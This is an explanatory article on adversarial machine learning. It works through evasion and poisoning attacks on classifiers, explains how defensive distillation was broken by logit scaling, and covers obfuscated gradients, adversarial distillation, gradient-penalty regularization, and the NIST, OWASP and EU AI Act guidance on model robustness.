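# Combining defensive distillation, regularization and outlier detection to protect machine-learning models, and keeping the defences up to date

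## The three defences and the attacks they are meant to stop

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Spam filters, malware scanners and image classifiers learn their rules from examples. An attacker can exploit this in two main ways, by giving the trained model an input designed to produce a wrong answer or by adding harmful examples to the training data. Researchers have proposed defences including defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first; regularization, which restrains a model during training; and outlier detection, which flags data that look abnormal. Security advice often also recommends monitoring the model after deployment and retraining it when something changes.

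Advice on protecting models tends to recommend these measures together. Isla Sibanda, in a 2025 article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, recommends that organisations continuously track a model's accuracy, error rates and unusual outputs. According to the article, defensive distillation and anomaly detection can both reveal that a model "deviates from its expected performance", and the organisation should then retrain regularly on adversarial examples and updated data. This is an odd description of distillation, which is a way of training a network and does not detect deviations. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), on the Neptune Blog, lists monitoring and defensive distillation alongside adversarial learning and differential privacy (which limits how much any single training record can affect a model). The lists differ, and Sibanda's omits regularization,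 but both reflect the expectation that several imperfect defences, kept up to date, will protect a model better than one. Whether they do depends partly on whether the same attack can get past all of them at once.

### Official guidance and legal duties

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the combined defences rather little support. It names three other classes of defence against manipulated inputs that have proved resilient so far. Adversarial training adds manipulated inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the model's most frequent answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee for changes up to a certain size. Formal verification uses logic solvers and similar tools to prove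 that no change within a given size alters the model's answer, but the computation scales badly to large networks.

That list does not include distillation, regularization or outlier detection. Vassilev and colleagues note that a well-known attack has been effective against defensive distillation. This was known well before 2025, since a speaker at a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published in 2019 had already placed distillation near the start of a history of defences that did not last. Vassilev and colleagues also report that detecting manipulated inputs is as difficult as building a model that withstands them. However, their chapter on poisoned training data includes outlier detection among the accepted ways of cleaning a dataset.

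Even among the three resilient classes, adversarial training and randomized smoothing usually make a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. The widely used learning algorithms also lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers have for some of their algorithms. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, so a new attack can defeat them.

OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a security guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, recommends that operators log how people use a model, limit how often each user can query it, flag inputs that differ greatly from the training data, and reveal less about the model's confidence. After an incident, teams should consider adding the new attack pattern to their tests and readjusting their detection thresholds. An older edition, *Threats through use*, gives a warning that applies to every detector: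 an odd input may be harmless, and an attacker can craft a malicious one that looks normal.

The EU's AI Act is making some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain biometric systems and the safety components of some regulated products. *Article 15*, as reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article prescribes no particular technique, so using or omitting distillation does not by itself determine whether a provider complies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 workshop paper by Nolte et al.,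 identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those of machine-learning research.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must monitor a high-risk system throughout its lifetime, collecting and analysing data on its performance to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

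These duties will apply later than planned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the high-risk obligations. The amending regulation of July 2026, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the products in Annex I. It sets new dates for parts of Chapter III but not for Chapter IX, which contains Article 72. Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with Chapter III, so it probably has little practical effect until Chapter III applies.

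### Attacks and attackers

An evasion attack targets a trained model. The attacker deliberately makes a small change to an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers evaded an image classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Another team examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimization. Much of the research on defences assumes mathematically optimized attacks, so good results there may not carry over to these simpler ones.

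Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who controls some of the examples can flip their labels so that the model learns to treat a kind of malicious file as safe. The attacker can also plant a backdoor, a small pattern that the model learns to associate with one class, so that it later assigns any input containing the pattern to that class. Some attackers only want to make the whole model useless.

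Retraining, which the advice recommends as a remedy, gives a poisoner another chance. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors guarding industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals change over time for ordinary reasons. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later.

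Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and its defences. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, which may be a label with a confidence score or just the label. Many real cases lie in between. For example, the attacker may know the type of model but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are more practical, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a defence performs in the worst case.

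When reading test results, it matters a great deal whether the attack was static or adaptive. A static attack ignores the defence in place, while an adaptive attack is designed to defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as part of the white-box setting, but it helps to separate the two, because a tester who has every parameter of a model can still run a standard attack that ignores the detector in front of it. Passing such a test shows only that a defence stops people who do not know about it. The survey describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones, and it cites a study by Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks.

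### How an attacker uses the gradient

A toy spam filter is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the filter measures two features of a message, each between 0 and 1: the share of sales language, *x*₁, and the similarity to the recipient's usual mail, *x*₂. From these it computes a raw score, or logit, for each class:

*z*(spam) = 4*x*₁ − *x*₂

*z*(legitimate) = *x*₁ + *x*₂

A message with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.7 gets logits of 1.7 and 1.3. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total:

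*p*(spam) = *e*^1.7 / (*e*^1.7 + *e*^1.3) ≈ 0.60

The filter therefore labels the message as spam, with 60% confidence. A deep network computes its logits through many layers, but its last step is usually the same.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a message that really is spam, a common choice is −ln *p*(spam), which is small when the filter is confidently right and grows as *p*(spam) falls. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each quantity that could change. During training, the slopes with respect to the model's weights (the 4, −1, 1 and 1 above) show how to adjust them to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the slopes with respect to the input. Here they are about −1.2 for *x*₁ and +0.8 for *x*₂, so using less sales language or making the message more like normal mail would raise the filter's error.

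The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, turns this into an attack with a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to *x*)

The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every feature by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.1 the message becomes (0.5, 0.8). The logits are now 1.2 and 1.3, the probability of spam falls to about 0.48, and the filter lets the message through.

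Researchers measure the size of such a perturbation in several ways, and a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which measure it uses. The L0 distance is the number of features changed, which is 2 here. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, about 0.14, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature, 0.1. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, so it is small in L0 and large in L-infinity, while faint noise over a whole photograph is large in L0 and small in L-infinity.

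The example also shows why inputs with many features are so vulnerable. The gap between the two logits was 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ = 0.4, and the attack moved it by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. For any linear model, the attack shifts the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute weights in the gap. With a thousand features and an average absolute weight of 0.1, that sum is 100, so the same shift of 0.5 needs an ε of just 0.005, and the change to each feature is too small for anyone to notice.

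A black-box attacker cannot compute these slopes but can estimate them. Raising *x*₁ by 0.01 and querying the filter again moves *p*(spam) from 0.599 to 0.606, which shows the slope's direction and steepness. Images have so many features that one extra query per feature adds up to a large number, which is why defenders limit queries. In OWASP's worked example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute. That may be optimistic, because Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take under 17 hours at the same rate. An attacker can also avoid querying the target by training a substitute model and attacking that instead. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another.

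The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and treats the slopes as constant along the way. In the toy filter, they become about a third steeper but keep their signs, and the method uses only the signs. In a deep network, even the signs can change as the input changes, so projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the permitted range around the original input, the attacker projects the result back to the nearest permitted point. With a limit of 0.1 and steps of 0.04, *x*₁ in the example would go from 0.6 to 0.56, 0.52 and then 0.48, which the projection corrects to 0.5.

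Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of examples, the developer runs projected gradient descent against the model as it currently stands, keeps the correct labels, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples. The next batch meets a slightly different model, so the attack starts afresh. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize the worst loss an attacker can cause within the limit:

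min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and *y* is the correct label. The procedure is slow because ten attack steps add ten gradient computations to every weight update. According to Vassilev and colleagues, stronger attacks during training produce a more resilient model. The formula fixes the kind and size of perturbation in advance, and training gives no assurance against other kinds or sizes.

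### Where each defence acts

Outlier detection can remove suspicious examples from the training data before the model learns from them, or flag abnormal inputs before anyone relies on the model's answers. After deployment, operators monitor the model's inputs, outputs and error rates for signs of attack or drift, and retrain the model if they find any. Regularization changes the training objective, typically by adding a penalty to the loss for large weights or large gradients with respect to the input. Defensive distillation also changes the objective by training a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities, which the developer evens out by dividing the logits by a large number called the softmax temperature.

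Regularization and distillation both change the gradient that the fast gradient sign method relies on. A small gradient can mislead a tester, because it may mean that the model has become less sensitive to its input, or only that the gradient has become hard to use while all the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call the second case gradient masking.

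## Defensive distillation: the 2015 proposal and how it was broken

Defensive distillation became the best-known case of gradient masking. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* as a general way to harden neural networks, and the attack they tried almost never succeeded against it. They also measured how small the network's gradients had become and took this as evidence of robustness. In 2016 two other researchers showed that what made the gradients small gave very little protection.

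Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had already developed distillation to compress models, by training a small network on the probabilities that a large one produces. These probabilities carry more information than plain labels. A badly written 7 might get a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues made the second network the same size as the first because they wanted resistance to attack rather than compression.

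### The training procedure

The method depends on the softmax temperature *T*. For a network with logits *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the probability of class *i* is

*F*ᵢ(*x*) = *e*^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σₗ *e*^(*z*ₗ/*T*)

With *T* = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. With ten classes, each probability approaches 0.1 as *T* grows. Defensive distillation then takes four steps:

1. Train a first network on the labelled data with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
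2. Run every training example through this network at the same temperature and record the probabilities, which serve as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the same examples, again at the high temperature, with the soft labels in place of the original ones.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

In the third step, the developer minimizes the cross-entropy between the two networks' outputs, −Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*x*) ln *F*ᵢᵈ(*x*), where *F*ᵈ is the second network. This loss is lowest when the two networks agree exactly. Papernot and colleagues noted that perfect training would therefore reproduce the first network, which had not been made robust. They answered that real training is never perfect and that the second network resisted attacks better in their experiments.

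Their main theoretical argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of slopes that records how each output probability responds to each input feature. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂*F*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ = (1/*T*) · *F*ᵢ · Σₗ *F*ₗ (∂*z*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ − ∂*z*ₗ/∂*x*ⱼ)

The factor 1/*T* suggests that a higher temperature makes every slope smaller. Take a classifier with three classes and logits of (5, 2, 1) for some image, and suppose that brightening one pixel lowers the first logit and raises the second, each at a rate of 1. At *T* = 1 the first class's probability falls at a rate of about 0.10 as the pixel brightens. At *T* = 100 the rate is only 0.003. (The rule does not hold for every increase. At *T* = 2 the rate is 0.16, because the softmax is less saturated there.)

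This calculation keeps the logits fixed while *T* changes. It also describes the network at its training temperature, whereas the deployed network runs at *T* = 1. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the lower sensitivity persists after the change to *T* = 1 because training stores it in the weights, but they said this needed further formal analysis.

### The results that made it look strong

The experiments used two standard image collections with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits in black and white) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Papernot and colleagues took 100 test images from each collection and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attacks per network. Their attack ranks pixels by their slopes in the Jacobian, sets the most useful ones to an extreme value, and stops if it has not succeeded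 after changing 112 features. Perturbation size is therefore measured in L0, the number of features changed.

Without distillation the attack succeeded 95.89% of the time on MNIST and 87.89% on CIFAR-10. With distillation at *T* = 100 the rates were 0.45% and 5.11%. Most of the improvement came between *T* = 1 and *T* = 20. On MNIST, for example, success fell from 91% at *T* = 1 to 24.67% at *T* = 5 and 1.34% at *T* = 20. Distillation reduced ordinary accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points on either dataset, which is a small loss for a defence.

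The gradients shrank even more. At *T* = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the network had become smoother around its inputs. But they were using 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and become zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so they should probably have suspected a problem with the arithmetic.

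A follow-up report by Papernot and McDaniel (2016), *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, also tested the defence against the fast gradient sign method. With a perturbation of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, the attack's success rate dropped from 88.03% to under 1.5% at *T* = 100. Like the attack in the 2015 paper, this one was not adapted to the defence, even though the attacker had full access to the network. The 2015 paper did consider an attacker who knows about the defence, but concluded that "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

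### Why the attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, examined the logits. During training, the softmax receives the logits divided by *T*, so a network trained at *T* = 100 needs logits about a hundred times larger than usual to reach a low loss.

The measurements roughly matched this. The sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one, an 83-fold increase. Step four then removes the division, so the softmax receives the enlarged logits at full size.

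In the three-class example, distillation at *T* = 100 would turn the logits (5, 2, 1) into (500, 200, 100), and the pixel would move the first two logits at a rate of 100 each. The second class's probability would be about *e*^(200−500) = *e*⁻³⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹³⁰. This is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

| Situation | Numbers entering the softmax | Probability of second class | Slope of first probability |
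|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, *T* = 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.047 | −0.10 |
| Same logits, *T* = 100 (the 2015 argument) | 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.003 |
| Distilled network, deployed at *T* = 1 | 500, 200, 100 | about 10⁻¹³⁰ | about −10⁻¹²⁸, stored as 0 |
| Distilled network, attacker divides logits by 100 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.047 | −0.10 |

As the last row shows, an attacker who has the network can restore the original gradient by dividing the logits by *T* before computing the softmax. Dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so any input that fools the divided version also fools the deployed one. The table also shows why the Jacobian argument fails. The factor 1/*T* reduces the slopes, but training multiplies the logits and their slopes by about *T*, which cancels the reduction.

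The 2015 results fit this explanation. Distillation at *T* = 1 still trains the second network on soft labels, yet it hardly helped on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than without distillation (92.78% against 87.89%). The protection appeared only as the temperature rose. Papernot and colleagues also tried fixed soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They thought these labels lacked information about which classes resemble each other. Another likely reason is that training on such labels does not push the network's logits to grow.

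Zero gradients do not explain every failed attack. An earlier version of the pixel-ranking attack uses the logits directly, so the saturated softmax does not affect it, but it still fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to how it scores pixels. It treats all changes in the logits as equally important, although moving a logit from −100 to −90 barely affects the output and moving the largest one from 10 to 0 changes it enormously. Distillation magnifies the irrelevant changes, so the attack fails to select useful pixels.

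### Two ways of breaking it

Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation with small changes to the pixel-ranking attack. They divided the logits by *T* before taking gradients of the resulting probabilities, and used a simpler scoring rule that let them choose pixels one at a time instead of in pairs. Against an MNIST network distilled at *T* = 100, the modified attack produced the intended wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time. These results show little sign that distillation gave any protection, though Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

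Their second paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built stronger attacks from scratch, one for each of the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances. The L2 version looks for the smallest change δ that moves an image *x* into a target class *t*:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ), with every pixel of *x* + δ between 0 and 1

*f*(*x*′) = max( max{*Z*(*x*′)ᵢ : *i* ≠ *t*} − *Z*(*x*′)ₜ , −κ )

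*Z* stands for the logits, and *f* measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit. In the distilled example, with the second class as the target, *f* starts at 500 − 200 = 300 and falls by 200 for each unit of change in the pixel. The attacker can follow this steep slope without knowing *T*. When the target's logit equals the highest other logit, *f* reaches zero. Setting κ above zero makes the search continue until the target's logit is higher by κ, which produces an example that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

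The constant *c* sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target class relative to keeping the change small. If *c* is too low, the attack never reaches the target class. If it is too high, the search moves to the target too quickly and makes a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good value by binary search. They write each pixel as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over *w*, so the pixels stay valid.

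They compared seven candidates for *f*. Those that used logits succeeded every time, while several that used probabilities often failed, even on an ordinary network. Cross-entropy, the preferred choice in earlier attacks, succeeded but produced adversarial examples further from the original image. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows very quickly further away, so no single value of *c* suits the whole search.

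All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, with and without distillation at *T* = 100. The average distances, with a randomly chosen target class, were as follows:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

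Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That is a little strong for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the L2 distance by about 80%. But the attack still succeeded every time, and an L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about 1% of its range. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The old pixel-ranking attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as the 2015 paper had reported. For the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example it found was −0.05, which is practically zero.

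High-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one, so the attack did not need the distilled network's gradients. With the confidence parameter κ set to 40, every example transferred. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer harder without preventing it.

Dividing the logits by *T* makes several of the old attacks work again, but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel responded to the successful attacks with an extended version of the defence that adds an outlier class. Other researchers tested distillation on malware detectors.

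### The same fault in other defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the mistake behind defensive distillation was common. They examined nine defences from a major conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven depended on gradients that an attacker could not readily use. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's designers had set.

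"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or that is numerically unstable. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. A few pass the input through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attacker can get around the first kind by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, the second by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and the third by rewriting the problem in variables that avoid the long chain.

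Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with an L-infinity limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence but computed gradients as if each step in the encoding were a ramp, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The combination did worse, apparently because its designers had trained it against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

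The study also lists checks that testers can use to spot problems. Iterative attacks should do at least as well as single-step ones, and white-box attacks at least as well as black-box ones. A larger permitted perturbation should increase the attacker's success rate, which should reach 100% when there is no limit. If random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, something is wrong with the gradients. Distillation was not among the nine defences, but it clearly fails the white-box check, because the original white-box attack succeeded 0.45% of the time on MNIST, while examples transferred from another network could succeed every time.

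Two of the nine defences did not rely on hidden gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. The standard version is far from secure, but it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 limit under attacks by people who were trying to break it.

### Robust distillation

Robust distillation, which most researchers call adversarial distillation, is a different technique that builds on that result. The teacher is a large, adversarially trained network, and a smaller student learns to match its probabilities on adversarial examples. The teacher therefore has some robustness to pass on, unlike the first network in defensive distillation. The purpose is also closer to Hinton's original one, because small networks gain less from adversarial training on their own and many devices cannot run large ones.

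A recent method comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*. For each training image they search within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 for two altered copies. The first, *x*ₛ, is an adversarial example for the student. The second, *x*ₜ, is a copy that the teacher finds no harder than the original, meaning that its loss there is no higher. A ten-step search alters both copies to make the student's answer on *x*ₛ and the teacher's answer on *x*ₜ as different as possible. The student then trains on the loss

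*L* = (1 − α) · KL( *p*ₜ(*x*ₜ) ‖ *p*ₛ(*x*ₛ) ) + α · KL( *p*ₜ(*x*ₛ) ‖ *p*ₛ(*x*ₛ) )

Here *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and α is 0.7. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose the attacked student gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for three classes, of which the first is correct. The teacher gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) on the easier copy of the image and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on the attacked image itself. The first divergence, which uses the easier copy, is 0.39, and the second, which uses the attacked image, is 0.09, so the loss is 0.3 × 0.39 + 0.7 × 0.09 ≈ 0.18. Both terms push the student towards the correct class, but the second has a target of 0.6 for that class rather than 0.8, because the teacher is less confident on the attacked image.

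Li and colleagues tested their students with AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks that has become a standard test. Their comparison includes several earlier methods. ARD (2020) introduces adversarial examples into distillation, RSLAD (2021) also uses the teacher's probabilities when generating those examples, and AdaAD (2023) searches for inputs on which teacher and student disagree. The student in these results is a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. CIFAR-100 is a harder collection with 100 classes.

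| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard adversarial training | 82.50% | 48.04% | 24.68% |
| Teacher's training method, without a teacher | 83.43% | 50.01% | 26.04% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 26.42% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 28.00% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 27.80% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 82.96% | 52.46% | 28.49% |
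| The teacher itself (larger network) | 84.75% | 54.33% | 29.19% |

The fairest baseline is probably the third row, where the student trains alone by the same method as the teacher. The new method scores about 2.5 points higher than that baseline on each dataset. Its lead over the best earlier method is under half a point, and Li and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves and report a single figure for each, so the ranking of the top methods could easily change. Their results pass one of the 2018 checks, which is that an attacker with full access to the model should do better than one without it. On CIFAR-10, the student keeps 56.47% accuracy under white-box projected gradient descent and about 66% under examples transferred from other networks.

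A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used RSLAD to train the same ResNet-18 student with different teachers on CIFAR-10. A teacher with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced one with 52.21%. Teacher size did not explain the pattern. The unhelpful teachers were very confident even on the student's adversarial examples, and their students' robustness peaked during training and then declined. When Lee and Chung made a good teacher's predictions more confident by mixing in more of the true label, the student became less stable. Their method gives less weight to training examples that affect the student but not the teacher, and it improved results under AutoAttack.

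The same researchers, Lee and Chung, have since proposed a cause in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026). They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks using six training methods and found 5,217 training images that every network misclassified under attack, even at its most robust point. For a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559, so the difficulty depends partly on the student's capacity. If the teacher is confident about such an image, the student cannot learn the feature behind that confidence and memorizes accidental noise instead. A teacher that is unsure about the image puts less pressure on the student to fit it. Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network, and their experiments on real images are consistent with it. They suggest choosing a teacher by its uncertainty on these images, which a developer can measure before distillation.

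These AutoAttack figures measure only how often known attacks failed, so a better attack could still lower them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) combines distillation with training that makes a network's robustness provable. On CIFAR-10, with a small L-infinity limit of 2/255, the student kept 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, against the teacher's 72.41%. The student's robustness was provable for 65.08% of test images, compared with almost none for the teacher. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.67% to 79.21%. At the more usual limit of 8/255, it fell by almost twenty points.

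## Regularization: penalties that make a model less sensitive to its input

Defensive distillation shrank a network's gradients but left adversarial examples easy to find. Regularization can shrink gradients more directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss. The term covers two different practices. Most developers regularize a model to prevent overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training data and does worse on new data. A smaller group of methods is meant to defend against attacks by penalizing sensitivity to small changes in the input. Advice to "use regularization" could mean either, and the evidence for the two differs a lot.

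### Ordinary regularization

Weight decay keeps the weights small by adding the sum of their squares, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Some defences also use dropout after training to measure a model's uncertainty. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability of, for example, 0.9 instead of 1, and shares the remainder among the other classes.

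There is little sign that dropout, label smoothing or weight decay stops an attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used dropout in all their networks, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled the undefended one. Papernot and colleagues tried fixed soft labels, which are effectively label smoothing, and found that they did little to stop their attack. They also ruled out weight decay as a defence because they expected it to cause underfitting, where a model is too constrained to learn even its training data well.

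A linear model shows why weight decay is a poor match for the problem. The most an attacker can shift the model's score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whereas weight decay penalizes the sum of their squares. With 1,000 weights of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score can shift by up to 1.0, and the squared weights add up to 10. A second model with one weight of 3.16 and 999 weights of zero has the same sum of squares, so weight decay penalizes both models equally, but an attacker can shift the second model's score by only 0.03.

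Stronger weight decay would shrink both sums, but also the scores of legitimate inputs. If every weight in the first model halves, the attacker's largest shift falls to 0.5, but the margin by which the model gets an ordinary input right also halves, so the attacker needs the same change to the input as before.

### Penalizing the gradient

For a deep network, the slopes of the loss with respect to the input take the place of the weights. Write *g* for this gradient and δ for the attacker's change. If the change is small, then

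loss(*x* + δ) ≈ loss(*x*) + Σⱼ *g*ⱼδⱼ

Under an L-infinity limit, no δⱼ can be larger than ε in either direction. The sum is therefore greatest when every δⱼ has size ε and the same sign as its slope, which gives

largest rise in loss ≈ ε · Σⱼ |*g*ⱼ| = ε‖*g*‖₁

The sum of absolute slopes, ‖*g*‖₁, is the L1 norm of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method makes the change that produces this rise. In the toy spam filter, the slopes were −1.2 and 0.8, so the L1 norm is 2.0 and the formula predicts a rise of 0.20 for ε = 0.1. The actual rise is 0.23, from 0.51 to 0.74, because the slopes become steeper as the input changes. In a deep network the error can be much larger, so the formula is reliable only very close to the original input.

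The obvious defence is to add the size of the gradient to the training loss. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun did this in 1992 to help networks generalize, under the name "double backpropagation". Like most later versions, theirs penalizes the squared Euclidean norm, which is easier to differentiate than the L1 norm:

minimize loss(*x*) + λ‖*g*‖₂²

With *d* input features, ‖*g*‖₁ is never more than √*d* times ‖*g*‖₂, so reducing one also lowers the upper bound on the other. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A Jacobian penalty is similar but penalizes the slopes of every output instead of the slopes of the loss, so it needs roughly one gradient computation per class.

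Papernot and colleagues considered this approach in 2015 and also rejected it. They argued that Jacobian penalties slow training, that small derivatives are hard or computationally demanding to achieve, and that a penalty on infinitesimal changes constrains the network only very near its training examples. The last objection is the most serious, because an attacker's changes are small but not infinitesimal.

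A network could also, in principle, reduce a gradient penalty by becoming overconfident, without becoming harder to fool. The result would be gradient masking. For example, multiplying both logits of the spam filter by 20 changes none of its decisions, but it raises the filter's confidence on the example message from 60% to 99.97% and reduces the L1 norm of the loss gradient from 2.0 to 0.03. The same change of 0.1 to each feature still gets the message through.

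### What the gradient penalty achieved

Ross and Doshi-Velez were, as far as they knew, the first to test double backpropagation as a defence. They used MNIST and two other collections of small images, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and notMNIST (letters in various fonts). On each dataset, they trained a small network with two convolutional layers in four ways: without a defence, with defensive distillation at *T* = 50, with adversarial training, and with the gradient penalty. They chose the λ that gave the best accuracy under attack while keeping at least 97% of normal accuracy. The adversarial training used single-step examples with ε = 0.3, so it was weaker than the version with projected gradient descent.

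The networks with the gradient penalty were the most robust to strong transferred attacks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at ε of 0.3 or below, but the penalty was usually better above that. Distillation was generally no better than no defence against adversarial examples generated from another network. The penalized networks also kept small but non-zero probabilities for the wrong classes, so their robustness does not seem to come from the overconfidence loophole.

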